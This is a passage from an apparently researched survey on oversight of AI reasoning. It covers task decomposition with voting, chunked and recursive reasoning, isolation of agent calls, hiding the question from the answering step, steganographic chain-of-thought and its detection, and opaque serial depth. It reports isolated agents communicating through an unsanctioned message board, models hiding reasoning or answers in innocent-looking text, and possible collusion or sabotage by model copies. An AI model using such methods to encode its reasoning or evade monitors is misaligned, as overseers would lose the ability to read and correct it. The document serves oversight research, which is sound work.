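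Each call gave the model the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move of another disk. The model returned a move and the resulting position, which the program passed to the next call. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before it answers.

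If each move goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of a flawless run is (1 − ε)^1,048,575. A 50% chance requires an ε of about 0.00000066, or one error in 1.5 million moves. Most of the model's answers had an error rate on the order of 1 in 1,000, so a run with one answer per move would probably have failed within a few thousand moves.

Voting closed the gap. For every move, the program collected answers until one of them had k more votes than any other. In the worst case, where all the wrong answers agree, the chance of choosing the right one is:

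P(correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Here p is the chance that a single answer is right. With a lead of three votes, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per answer becomes about 1 in a billion per move. With the same lead, a run has at least an even chance of being flawless if no more than 0.86% of single answers are wrong.

The program also discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because they tended to come from confused reasoning. About 10% of the overlong answers were wrong.

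The full run contained no errors. It needed at least three answers per move, or more than 3.1 million in total, and the first three answers for each move accounted for nearly all the cost. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that choosing GPT-4.1 mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered. According to their formula, the cost grows only slightly faster than the number of moves. Assigning more moves to each call would have cost more, because answers count as votes for the same option only if their whole sequences match. If a model gets 99% of single moves right, assigning 100 moves to each call multiplies the cost by about 2.7, and assigning 1,000 multiplies it by about 23,000.

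The hardest move, number 10,241, took 18 rounds of voting. Some calls treated the wrong end of a list as the top of a peg and moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. Two versions of this mistake had the same move but different resulting positions, so their votes counted separately.

This handover is about as easy to read as a bottleneck can be. Twenty disks have 3²⁰ legal positions, about 3.5 billion, so a position holds less than 32 bits, about as much as four characters of plain text. Each move also has only one correct result, so a call can't pass on anything else without making a detectable error. An ordinary program can check all million moves, so nobody has to read them.

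### Why a known method makes the task easier

Meyerson and colleagues put the method in the prompt because they wanted to test whether models could carry out a plan, not whether they could find one. The puzzle was also convenient because the current position contains everything a later call needs. In most work, a later call would also need to know why someone rejected an approach or what a customer meant. The puzzle's single correct answer also made votes easy to count and let the researchers measure error rates before paying for the full run.

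Errors in the puzzle were also rare and spread fairly evenly over the moves. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that voting can fail on a much shorter task where errors don't follow this pattern. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n pieces swap places along a row, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The researchers again supplied the method and gave each move to a separate call. With voting, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of runs with 11 pieces per side but none with 13, which take 195 moves.

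The model made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time and kept making the same mistake. Voting lowers accuracy on those moves. If 40% of answers are right and the rest agree on one wrong move, choosing the first move to lead by three votes gives the right one only 23% of the time. The hard moves differed between models and puzzle sizes. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved every run with 14 pieces per side, none with 15 and 96% with 16.

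A call given only the current state can't detect an earlier call's mistake. Pushkin and Abbé addressed this by having the model predict eight moves at a time when its one-move answers disagreed. The model made these predictions from both the current position and the one before it, and the program counted votes from them. This raised o4-mini's success rate with 13 pieces from 0% to 76%, but it also partly relaxed the restriction, because each call did more reasoning on its own.

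*Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an article from Cognizant, whose laboratory ran the Hanoi experiment, suggests using the same approach in hospitals, factories and government. Someone would first have to find a suitable way to divide the work in those settings. Meyerson and colleagues took a first step by having models split up multiplication problems themselves and vote on how to split them. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

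They also argue that small steps make a system safer, because each call receives little information and has little influence, and several agents working independently on each step would find it harder to collude. But the calls are less independent than this suggests. In the Hanoi run, the first two answers to a move were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, especially when the program repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them. If copies of a model share a tendency to sabotage a certain kind of step, the sabotaged answers will outvote the honest ones.

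### Reasoning in chunks

Most problems don't have a state as compact as a list of disks. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) let a model work out what to carry over. The title refers to Markov processes, in which the next step depends only on the current state.

The model reasons in chunks of 8,000 tokens. At the end of a chunk, the program deletes everything except the question, roughly the first 100 tokens of reasoning and the last 4,000. The model then writes up to 4,000 more tokens, and the program repeats the deletion. Five chunks allow 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens of reasoning. The program also clears the stored keys and values and recomputes them from the remaining text, so they can't carry over information from the deleted text, as DeLise and Cromelin observed them doing with sliding windows.

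During training, the model gets a reward if its final answer is correct. This teaches it to write, near the end of each chunk, whatever it will need later, even though nobody asks it for a summary.

Aghajohari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason in chunks, using about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They compared it with the same model trained to reason for up to 24,000 tokens without a break. The chunked version did better on three mathematics competitions, and about the same or slightly better on science questions and programming. It also kept improving when allowed to reason for up to 128,000 tokens, while the other version levelled off near the length it had been trained on. For reasoning that averages about 95,000 tokens, they estimated that training would take 7 months on one H100 chip with chunks and 27 months without.

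With the same total of 24,000 tokens, 4,000-token chunks gave slightly worse results than 8,000-token chunks, and 2,000-token chunks gave clearly worse results. Larger models could work in chunks without special training. With 16,000-token chunks, GPT-OSS-120B answered 161 questions correctly on a hard science test, against 159 with unbroken reasoning. Without that training, models were more limited on crosswords, because a solver has to keep track of a whole grid and can lose words it has already found.

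With chunking, a reviewer can be sure that a chunk didn't get a fact from earlier reasoning if the fact isn't in the question or the roughly 4,100 tokens carried over. But a fact can pass from chunk to chunk, so tracing its origin may mean reading every chunk. There may also be more to read, since long reasoning takes less compute with chunking.

This is also the kind of training Ought wanted to avoid, because a single reward for the final answer shapes the model's work on all the chunks together. The reward doesn't require the carried text to mean the same thing to a person as it does to the model.

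### Models that call themselves

Chunking limits how much of its own reasoning a model can see, while *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) limits how much of a long input enters the model's context. The program stores the input as a variable in a Python session and gives the main model only its length, its opening and instructions for accessing it. The model then writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and send them to other model calls. The main model sees only a short excerpt of whatever the code prints, and the full results stay in variables.

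The researchers used GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls on pieces of the input. They compared this setup with GPT-5 reading the whole input, and with a version that could run code but couldn't call other models.

| Task | Input length (tokens) | GPT-5 reading directly | Code only | Code and calls on pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a body of code | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
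| Research across 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| Labelling and counting entries | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| Comparing pairs of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

The first two rows mainly show the benefit of handling inputs that exceed GPT-5's limit of 272,000 tokens. The last two rows give a fairer comparison because their inputs fit within that limit. In the labelling task, the gain came from the calls on pieces, since code alone did worse than reading directly. The gain of 12 points amounts to 6 of 50 tasks, and the average cost rose from $0.14 to $0.43 per task. In the pairs task, most of the gain came from code, which can loop over thousands of pairs without skipping or repeating any.

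The main model's code is a readable plan of how it divided the work, but the model's transcript contains only excerpts, so a reviewer also needs copies of the variables and of every call on a piece. The main model's small context does not restrict what it can learn, because it can look up any part of the input. The calls on pieces are more restricted. In the version shown in the table, they are ordinary model calls that receive only the text the code sends them.

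### Helpers compared with a single agent

These gains came from long inputs. In ordinary agent work, the benefit of splitting a task among helpers depends on how closely its steps are connected. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with three existing designs that use helpers and with a new one. The results below are for GPT-5.6 Luna, with at most four agents per task.

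| Type of task | Single agent | Three existing designs | New design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line work | 77.1 | 69.1 to 73.1 | 75.1 |
| Writing a whole code repository | 54.1 | 45.4 to 52.3 | 53.3 |
| Research reports | 52.8 | 50.9 to 54.2 | 55.7 |
| Everyday office tasks | 62.3 | 62.8 to 67.2 | 74.4 |

Yuan and colleagues explain the pattern with a diagram of the task in which each step is linked to every later step that needs it. A link is a "bridge" if removing it would split the diagram into two separate parts. Their design starts a helper only where it predicts a bridge. Programming tasks had few bridges, while the everyday tasks averaged 2.82. Using more helpers than that did not improve results, and with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the score on everyday tasks fell from 71.8 to 64.0 when the limit rose from four agents to six.

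Bridges are also good places for a reviewer to look, because everything one part of the work needs from the other must pass through them. In a task with few bridges, a helper needs either a very long briefing or access to shared files, and both make the handover harder to follow.

Some of the benefit of helpers may come from the extra work they do. On research reports, the new design wrote 25 million tokens, while the single agent wrote 9 million. To control for this kind of difference, Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single agent and five multi-agent designs the same total number of reasoning tokens to answer questions that required several facts from different sources.

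They also give a mathematical reason to expect the single agent to win. Let C be everything the single agent can see and M the messages that agents compute from C. Anyone who has C could produce M and then follow the same procedure as the agent that receives M. So the lowest achievable error rates satisfy:

Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M)

This assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered texts, and well-chosen messages can help when they do.

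The single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens. With 500 tokens, it averaged 39.0% across four models and two sets of questions. A sequence of agents passing messages averaged 37.6%, and agents working on separate subtasks in parallel averaged 34.2%. A designer who wants readable messages between agents might well accept the sequence's 1.4-point loss, although the questions were short and losses could build up over a longer task.

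### Covering every shared resource

All these designs assume that calls can exchange information only through the channels the designer intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

Isolation therefore has to extend beyond each call's context to every resource that one call can change and another can read, including folders, databases, caches, logs, web services and the system that scores the work. The safest approach is to start each call in a fresh copy of its environment and send everything it passes on through one recorded channel. If calls have to share a code repository, the reviewer should treat every change to it as a message.

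To test for leaks between calls, a designer can plant a random code word in one call's context, tell that call to leave it out of its note, and search everything that later calls can reach. Finding the word would prove there is a leak, but the search would miss information passed on in other words. The usual check for leakage is broader. The designer changes what the first call sees, lets that call act on its surroundings, and gives the second call exactly the same note as before. If the second call behaves differently on average over many runs, information is reaching it by some route other than the note.

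## Making written reasoning the only route to the answer

When a model reasons in chunks, the program deletes most of the earlier text but keeps the question. The model can therefore answer from the question without using what it wrote, and a person reading the reasoning may not notice. Some researchers prevent this by hiding the question when the model gives its answer, so that anything it uses from the question must be in the written text. Even then, people may be unable to read all the information the text carries.

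### How a model can bypass its reasoning

Suppose a user asks which of four materials conducts electricity and hints that it is copper. The model could choose copper because of the hint, then write a sound paragraph about free electrons before answering, even though it would give the same answer without the paragraph.

A model can answer directly from the prompt without relying on its written reasoning, which Jia, Benton and Easley call a prompt-to-answer shortcut in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026). *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary training rewards a correct answer whether or not it depends on the reasoning, so this training does little to prevent the shortcut. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that there is no specific reason why a chain of thought must reflect the true reasoning process. *Not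 All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) cites evidence that researchers can decode a model's final answer from its internal numbers well before a monitor can detect it in the text.

Jia and colleagues leave the question visible and train the model to pass the relevant information through its written reasoning. This made shortcuts easier to see in the reasoning and, in some settings, made models less likely to follow wrong hints. But the training only creates a tendency, which later training could weaken, whereas removing the question from the answering step blocks the direct route from question to answer.

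### An early design with separate components

*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) divides each step of reasoning between two models. A selection model reads the question and a labelled list of facts, and outputs only the labels of the facts it selects, which stops it from inventing any. An inference model then receives those facts without the question and writes a conclusion that follows from them. The program adds the conclusion to the list and repeats the cycle.

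In one example, the question is how to reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The selection model picks two facts about runways, and the inference model infers that an airport runway is a kind of pathway for aeroplanes. In the next cycle, the selection model combines that conclusion with the fact that more pathways usually mean less congestion, and the inference model infers that more runways would reduce congestion.

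A third model, the halter, decides when to stop. It sees the question and the latest conclusion, and judges whether it can answer. If it can, it chooses the multiple-choice option that best matches the conclusion, this time without seeing the question.

Creswell and Shanahan tested whether the answers came from the facts by supplying facts from an unrelated problem. Two comparison models that could see the question still answered 30% and 23% of the science questions correctly, while the divided system answered 9%. Part of this gap is probably because the divided system can return "Unknown" instead of guessing. With the right facts, the divided system scored 72.4%, and the comparison models scored 64.6% and 50.0%. The method needs someone to supply the relevant facts, which is often impossible outside a benchmark.

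The selection model can still influence the answer through its choice of facts. But Creswell and Shanahan trained each component separately and never rewarded the whole system for a correct final answer, so training did little to encourage the selection model to pass on hidden hints.

### Markovian training

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, use one model for everything and let it write freely. They call the method Markovian because the answer depends only on the current text. Training has five steps:

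1. The model reads a question and writes a text of limited length, between 50 and 150 tokens depending on the task.
2. The program removes the question. The same model reads the text alone and assigns a probability to the correct answer.
3. A frozen copy of the original model also writes a text and assigns a probability, which provides a baseline.
4. The program calculates a reward from the two probabilities.
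5. The model writes several texts for the same question. Training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The reward is:

R = ln π(answer | text) − ln π′(answer | text′)

Here π is the probability from the model in training, π′ is the probability from the frozen copy, and text′ is the frozen copy's text. If the model in training gives the correct answer a probability of 60% and the frozen copy gives it 20%, the reward is ln 3, or about 1.1.

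A further term penalises the model for wording that the original model would have been unlikely to use, which discourages strange codes. Another term directly trains the model to get the right answer from a given text. This second term could in principle help a private code develop, because the writer and the reader learn together. Leaving it out lowered average accuracy moderately, from 66.6% to 62.0%, so a designer worried about codes could do without it.

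The answering step has to process the written reasoning from scratch, because the keys and values stored for each word as the model writes it already contain information about the question. Blocking attention to the question's own words would still let that information reach the answer, in the same way that models could recall codes from outside a sliding window. Viteri and colleagues therefore give the answering step only the written reasoning and any part of the answer already produced.

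### The cost in accuracy

A 2026 revision of the paper gives these results for Llama 3.1 8B, including a version trained in the same way but with the question still visible during the answering step:

| Task | Before training | Question hidden | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
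| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| SVAMP (short arithmetic problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Average | 19.2% | 66.6% | 70.2% |

Hiding the question lowered scores by 3.6 percentage points on average. Scores fell by 6.2 points on GSM8K and 13.2 on MMLU, while the differences on the other three tasks were small enough to be due to chance. A designer should therefore measure the loss on the intended task instead of relying on the average.

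The large gains over the untrained model are less informative about the method. In the sliding-window tests described earlier, Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.8% on grade-school mathematics with full attention, so the untrained model's 19.6% on GSM8K probably reflects the short token limit more than its ability. In a sample problem about the weights of two frogs, the untrained model reached the limit just after setting up the equation. In a sample addition problem, it used its 150 tokens to give general advice on how to add numbers. Much of what the model learned in training may have been how to answer more briefly.

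Both trained versions had the same length limits, so the 3.6-point gap doesn't include any accuracy lost to the limits themselves. Training also didn't always work. Qwen3 4B rose from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K, but only from 0.0% to 0.5% on addition.

The method suits questions with short answers. If the task is to correct a long contract, the answering step needs the contract, so the written reasoning would have to include it. Limiting the answering step to that reasoning would then restrict it little.

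### What the corruption tests show

To compare the two trained versions, Viteri and colleagues damaged the written text by deleting random tokens, replacing characters, replacing digits, or cutting text from the beginning or the end. Averaged over all the question-answering tasks and types of damage, the version with the question hidden lost 8.9 points more accuracy than the other. The difference was 25.0 points on ARC-Challenge and 5.3 on GSM8K.

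The version that could see the question lost slightly more accuracy on addition. Neither version can add 15 numbers without writing down intermediate sums, so both depend on their written reasoning. Hiding the question makes more difference when the model could have answered correctly without its reasoning.

If a model sees only the written reasoning, damaging that text should make its answers worse, so results showing this effect mostly confirm that the bottleneck works. They don't show that people can understand the text, because damage would also make the answers worse if the text were a code that people couldn't read.

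They also don't show which part of the text mattered. In the frog problem, the trained model's text repeats that the largest frog weighs 120 pounds and that this is 10 times the weight of the smallest. It then calculates the difference and ends by stating that the largest frog weighs 108 pounds more. The answering step could follow the calculation, redo it from the repeated facts, or copy the last number.

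On ARC-Challenge, the version with the question hidden lost 43.9 points more than the other version when the beginning of the text was cut, but only 6.9 points more when the end was cut. This could be because the answer often came early in the texts, followed by its justification, but someone would have to read a sample to check.

### Why a length limit does not make text readable

A token chosen freely from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry log₂(50,000) bits, or about 15.6. A text of 200 tokens can therefore carry:

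200 × log₂(50,000) ≈ 3,100 bits

Choosing among four answers takes only 2 bits, and even a single token can carry more than that, so no length limit can stop the text from conveying a multiple-choice answer. A very tight limit may even encourage the model to state the answer and leave out the reasoning.

Normal English carries much less than 3,100 bits because many words are predictable. But if the writer can choose between two equally natural wordings once every ten tokens, a 200-token text contains 20 such choices. That is enough to encode more than a million different messages, and every version would look ordinary.

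A length limit restricts how much of a long input can pass through. A model can't copy a 10,000-word document into 200 tokens of plain English, so it has to select the important parts. For short questions, the limit provides little protection.

The simplest way to exploit the spare capacity is to state the answer outright. If the model can work out the answer before it starts writing, "The answer is 108" can earn as much reward as a full solution. Viteri and colleagues argue that hard questions prevent this, because the model can't solve them while reading and has to work them out in the text. This is convincing for an 8-billion-parameter model adding 15 numbers, but less so for stronger models, which can solve more problems without written steps. The researchers claim only that the text is sufficient for the answer, and they acknowledge that the model could reach an answer first and then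 write a justification.

### How often training produces codes

Markovian training alone gives a model little incentive to write its reasoning in a code. Stating the answer plainly earns the same reward, and the training penalises unusual wording. The incentive changes if developers also penalise certain content, for example by training the model against a monitor that reads its reasoning.

*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought* (Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues, 2025) gives three demonstrations in which pressure on the reasoning during training led models to encode parts of it. The models also applied their encoding to strings that had never appeared in that training. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a 2026 conference paper, found that training only on outputs can also make reasoning less revealing. A model that learns to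 produce safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning too, and if that reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely, training reinforces both.

Hiding real reasoning inside text that appears to be about something else is different from writing in code. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, report that nobody has yet observed such hidden reasoning in a production model. They tried to teach it to models through examples in the prompt, reinforcement learning and training on worked solutions.

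The models easily learned to pass on a hidden message, and to reason in an unreadable format that was not disguised as innocent text. They usually needed worked solutions to learn to reason inside innocent-looking text. Learning this took 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as learning to pass on messages, and some models never learned it within the researchers' limits. On one task with many arbitrary choices, however, all three methods worked. Schulz and colleagues note that real agent transcripts contain similar choices, such as variable names in code.

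These results are only partly reassuring for a system that hides the question. A model that can solve the problem before writing just has to pass on the answer in a hidden message, which is the easy part. It needs to disguise its reasoning only when the problem is too hard to solve that way. Schulz and colleagues also tested the most capable models only with examples in the prompt, which they consider their weakest method.

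Models also have limited control over what they write while reasoning, which makes it harder for them to hide their reasoning. OpenAI called this good news for safety in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026). The AI Security Institute reported in December that newer models control their visible reasoning better when asked to, so this obstacle is shrinking.

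### What paraphrasing can detect

If a code depends on exact wording, rewriting the text with the same meaning should destroy it. Liu and colleagues turn this into a score:

P = (ln p′ − ln p) / −(ln p′ + ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gives its answer after the original text, and p′ is the probability after a paraphrase. A score near zero means the wording made little difference. If the probability falls from 90% to 30%, the score is −0.84.

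The score exaggerates small changes when the model is very confident. A fall from 99% to 97% gives a score of −0.50, although it would hardly ever change the answer, so a score means little without a comparison. Liu and colleagues compared their coded models with the same model before they taught it a code.

To create test cases, researchers trained an open 7-billion-parameter model on solutions to three kinds of puzzle, in which a fixed codebook replaced numbers and important words. Another model then paraphrased the reasoning. The score distinguished the coded models from the uncoded one, but the difference was largest early in training and tended to shrink later, most clearly on one kind of puzzle. Developers should therefore run this test throughout training, since a single check at the end could miss a code.

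Paraphrasing can't detect a message carried by the content itself, such as which of two examples the model mentions first. It also leaves plainly stated answers and false justifications intact. If the model does worse after paraphrasing, that doesn't prove its reasoning contained a code, because the paraphraser may have dropped a number or blurred a distinction.

As a defence, a designer can also paraphrase every text before the answering step sees it. This would disrupt many codes, but very little information has to survive to pass on an answer. If a paraphraser removed 99% of the 3,100 bits, the remaining 31 would still be far more than the two that a four-way choice requires. If the model trains with the paraphraser in place, it may also learn a code that survives paraphrasing.

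### What other models can detect

If Llama were writing in a private code, models that never learned the code shouldn't benefit from its texts. Viteri and colleagues tested this by giving the texts Llama wrote for GSM8K math problems to Mistral 7B, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, a much older and weaker model. As Llama's training progressed, these models also gave the correct answers a higher probability after reading its texts. The researchers argue that GPT-2 couldn't decode a sophisticated code, so the texts must contain reasoning in ordinary language.

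This is good evidence that the answer was not in a private code, but weaker evidence that the other models followed the reasoning, because texts like the one about the frogs state the answer at the end, where even GPT-2 might find it. The researchers have not yet tested whether people can follow the texts.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) propose judging reasoning partly by how well weaker models can use it, since a weaker model may have to monitor a stronger one. A weaker model may fail because the subject is difficult, so failure alone doesn't show that the reasoning is written in code. If it succeeds, people still may not be able to follow the reasoning, because models trained on similar data may share conventions that people don't recognise. The weaker model can also reach the right answer from reasoning that doesn't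 show why the stronger one chose it.

A stricter test would delete the final answer, and every earlier mention of it, before giving the text to another model. If that model can still work out the answer, the text contains usable information beyond the answer. Testing the same model with only the question would show how much the text adds. The designer can also change one intermediate result and see whether the original model's answer changes to match. In the frog problem, if the designer changes the smaller frog's weight from 12 to 20 pounds and removes the stated answer, the model should answer 100 instead of 108. An answer of 108 would suggest that the model had ignored the written step and recalculated the weight from the other facts.

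Designers should also test whether the model can answer each question correctly without writing any reasoning. If it can, hiding the question can't show that the written reasoning produced the answer.

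## Limiting how much a model computes between written steps

Hiding the question makes a model's answer depend on its written reasoning, but a model that solves the problem before it writes anything can state the result. How much it can work out beforehand depends partly on how many steps of computation it can do in a row without producing text. An ordinary transformer's architecture limits this number. Some newer designs relax the limit to improve accuracy or save money, and in 2026 researchers proposed ways to measure by how much.

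### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Each run of a 30-layer transformer goes through the layers in order, because each layer needs the output of the one below. A layer can make many calculations at once, such as comparing a word with thousands of earlier ones, but that doesn't help when each step of a problem depends on the result of the previous step.

The model also stores keys and values for earlier tokens, but it can't use them to continue a calculation past its last layer. As Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, later tokens can use a stored result from layer 20 only in the layers above 20. A calculation that stays inside the network therefore keeps moving up and runs out of layers after 30, however many tokens the model processes. It can return to the bottom only as a written token, which carries far less information than the internal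 state.

### Opaque serial depth

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation a system can perform without passing through a point people can read. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures it by breaking the calculation down into a circuit of simple operations, each of which combines at most two numbers. The depth of the circuit is the number of operations on its longest path. For example, adding 1,152 numbers has a depth of 11, because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the 576 results in pairs, and so on. Counting operations avoids arguments about what counts as a layer.

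Many circuits can perform the same calculation, so the definition uses the shallowest:

depth of f = the smallest value, over all circuits that compute f, of the longest path

Here f is the calculation that the network performs. The circuits must also be of reasonable size, which rules out a giant table of answers to every possible input. Researchers usually can't find the shallowest circuit, but the depth of any correct circuit is an upper bound on the minimum depth. For a language model, the researchers mark the prompt and the written tokens as readable and count only the longest path between readable points.

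If the 30-layer model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it performs 30,000 layers of computation in sequence, but a readable token appears after every 30 layers, so its opaque depth is 30 layers. If it instead writes nothing and feeds the state of its top layer back into its bottom layer 1,000 times, its opaque depth is 30,000 layers, because it performs the same number of layers in sequence without producing anything people can read along the way.

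To convert layers into operations, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each token, S is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 30 layers, d = 4,096 and S = 131,072, the depth is 30 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 2,460. Doubling the length of the text adds only 30. Feeding the state back for 1,000 tokens multiplies the depth by 1,000, to about 2.5 million.

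Some kinds of feedback add less opaque depth. In a network where each layer passes a running summary to the same layer at the next token, a path can move up one layer or across one token, but never back down. So with 30 layers and 1,000 tokens, the longest path has about 1,030 moves. A memory that stores internal states between conversations is worse than any of these designs, because each conversation can build on states from earlier ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that its opaque depth has no fixed limit.

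Complexity theory gives some reason to think that shallow computation restricts what a model can plan. If widely believed conjectures hold, shallow circuits can't solve some problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time, including a standard form of planning under uncertainty. These results describe how difficulty grows with problem size, so they don't give a depth below which a particular model couldn't plan an attack.

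Sheffield and colleagues hope that many dangerous projects, such as secretly setting up a copy of a model inside a company, require a model to make a plan and revise it repeatedly. A shallow model would have to do this in writing. They accept that a model could cause other harm without much sequential reasoning.

### What counts as a readable point

The result depends heavily on which points someone marks as readable. Sheffield and colleagues, who first published their version in September 2026 on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted a rule that would settle this before a model is trained. They count an output as readable if it meets three conditions:

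1. The model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
2. Developers have not added outputs that lack a human meaning, apart from a few markers with known uses.
3. Developers have not modified the model to treat the outputs as a different kind of data, such as an encoded copy of its internal state.

They add that training must not send error signals back through the output. In ordinary training, choosing a token interrupts these signals. If they could pass through, training would adjust each output to help the next step, whether or not people could still understand it.

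The table applies these rules to a 30-layer model that reasons for 1,000 tokens.

| Design | What returns to the bottom layer | Opaque depth (layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | A written token | 30 |
| All layers run four times per token | A written token | 120 |
| Invented vocabulary | A token with no human meaning | 30,000 |
| Blended tokens | A weighted mixture of several tokens | 30,000 |
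| State feedback | The top layer's internal state | 30,000 |

A model's depth stays the same through ordinary post-training, such as rewarding correct answers, penalising long reasoning or training on another model's output, even if the reasoning becomes garbled. The measure deliberately depends only on the architecture, the training recipe and how the developer will run the model. A rule that also required legible text couldn't be applied until training had finished, and it would give developers a reason to train the reasoning to look like clean English, which could make it less faithful. Low depth therefore guarantees that a model writes tokens frequently, but those tokens could still be dishonest or unreadable, for example if the model writes in code.

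The measure also covers systems that make several model calls. An agent that clears its context and continues from a written summary has the same depth as a single run of the model. If it saved internal states instead, or if several agents exchanged them, the depth would add up along the longest chain. Depth does not measure how much a group of such agents could compute in parallel, so Sheffield and colleagues also propose measuring the total computation done by models that interact without readable text between them.

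Training a shallow model on a deep model's outputs could undermine the limit on computation. The deep model might learn a skill that the shallow one could not discover by itself, such as hiding its reasoning in ordinary text, and pass it on through those outputs. The researchers recommend that companies disclose whether they train shallow models this way.

### The depth of open models

For Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, Sheffield and colleagues calculate an upper bound of 1,954 operations. The model has 22 layers with a 512-token attention window, which contribute 73 operations each, and 4 layers that can read the whole context of 32,768 tokens, which contribute 79 each. The difference comes from adding up information over more tokens, which takes six more rounds of pairing. Choosing the output token takes another 32:

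22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

Brown-Cohen and colleagues had calculated 4,490 by hand for the same model, and their automatic calculator gave 5,728. The bounds differ mainly because Redwood's rules count any function of two 32-bit values as a single operation. Gemma's internal numbers are 16 bits, so two fit into one value, and several small operations can often be merged into one. Depths are comparable only if they were calculated by the same method.

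Depth has grown slowly in open models. It has been roughly proportional to the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses for each token, so depth doubles when that number grows about 16-fold. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers scale models in the usual way, depth would double every three to four years. Sheffield and colleagues report that no open model that reasons in text has a depth of more than 17,000 operations, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that.

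Much of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth comes from a procedure that repeatedly rescales a table of 16 numbers. Each of the model's 61 layers does this twice, using 100 operations each time, for a total of 12,200. Because the procedure has no learned weights and handles so little data, it can't be doing any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call its large contribution to depth a flaw in their definition. They suggest making exceptions for such cases or developing a measure that gives less weight to long chains of tiny calculations.

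Kimi-K3 is a less clear case. Many of its layers keep a running summary of earlier text instead of using full attention, which allows longer chains of computation. The researchers consider this somewhat concerning, though probably less so than reaching the same depth by stacking more layers.

### A model that revises all its words at once

Google's DiffusionGemma shows that the amount of computation between readable points can depend on which points we count as readable. The model starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, usually 12 to 16, rather than writing from left to right. Between revisions, it passes on the current tokens, which people can read. It also passes on, for each position, an unreadable list of numbers that blends the tokens it is considering.

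*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates that DiffusionGemma has an opaque depth of 608,016 operations if nobody can read what passes between revisions. That is 28.6 times the depth of the Gemma 4 model it is based on. If people can read what passes between revisions, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model.

To find out which figure was more appropriate, the researchers removed every token with a probability below 3% from the blends. The model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and programming. In replies to 800 user prompts, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled the word that finally appeared at or near the same position. Most of the information passing between revisions therefore seems to be guesses about the final text.

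This supports the lower figure for the current model, but less firmly than a limit in the architecture would. The filtered blends still contained the exact probabilities of the remaining tokens, which could in principle carry information. The released model passes on the complete blends, so a developer relying on this result would have to run it with the filter. Sheffield and colleagues count DiffusionGemma as deep because nobody trained the blends to correspond to anything people understand. Engels and colleagues warn that different training could make such a model more opaque.

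Monitors that read only the final text did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4. However, DiffusionGemma writes long answers as several blocks in order, so these tests partly measured ordinary written reasoning.

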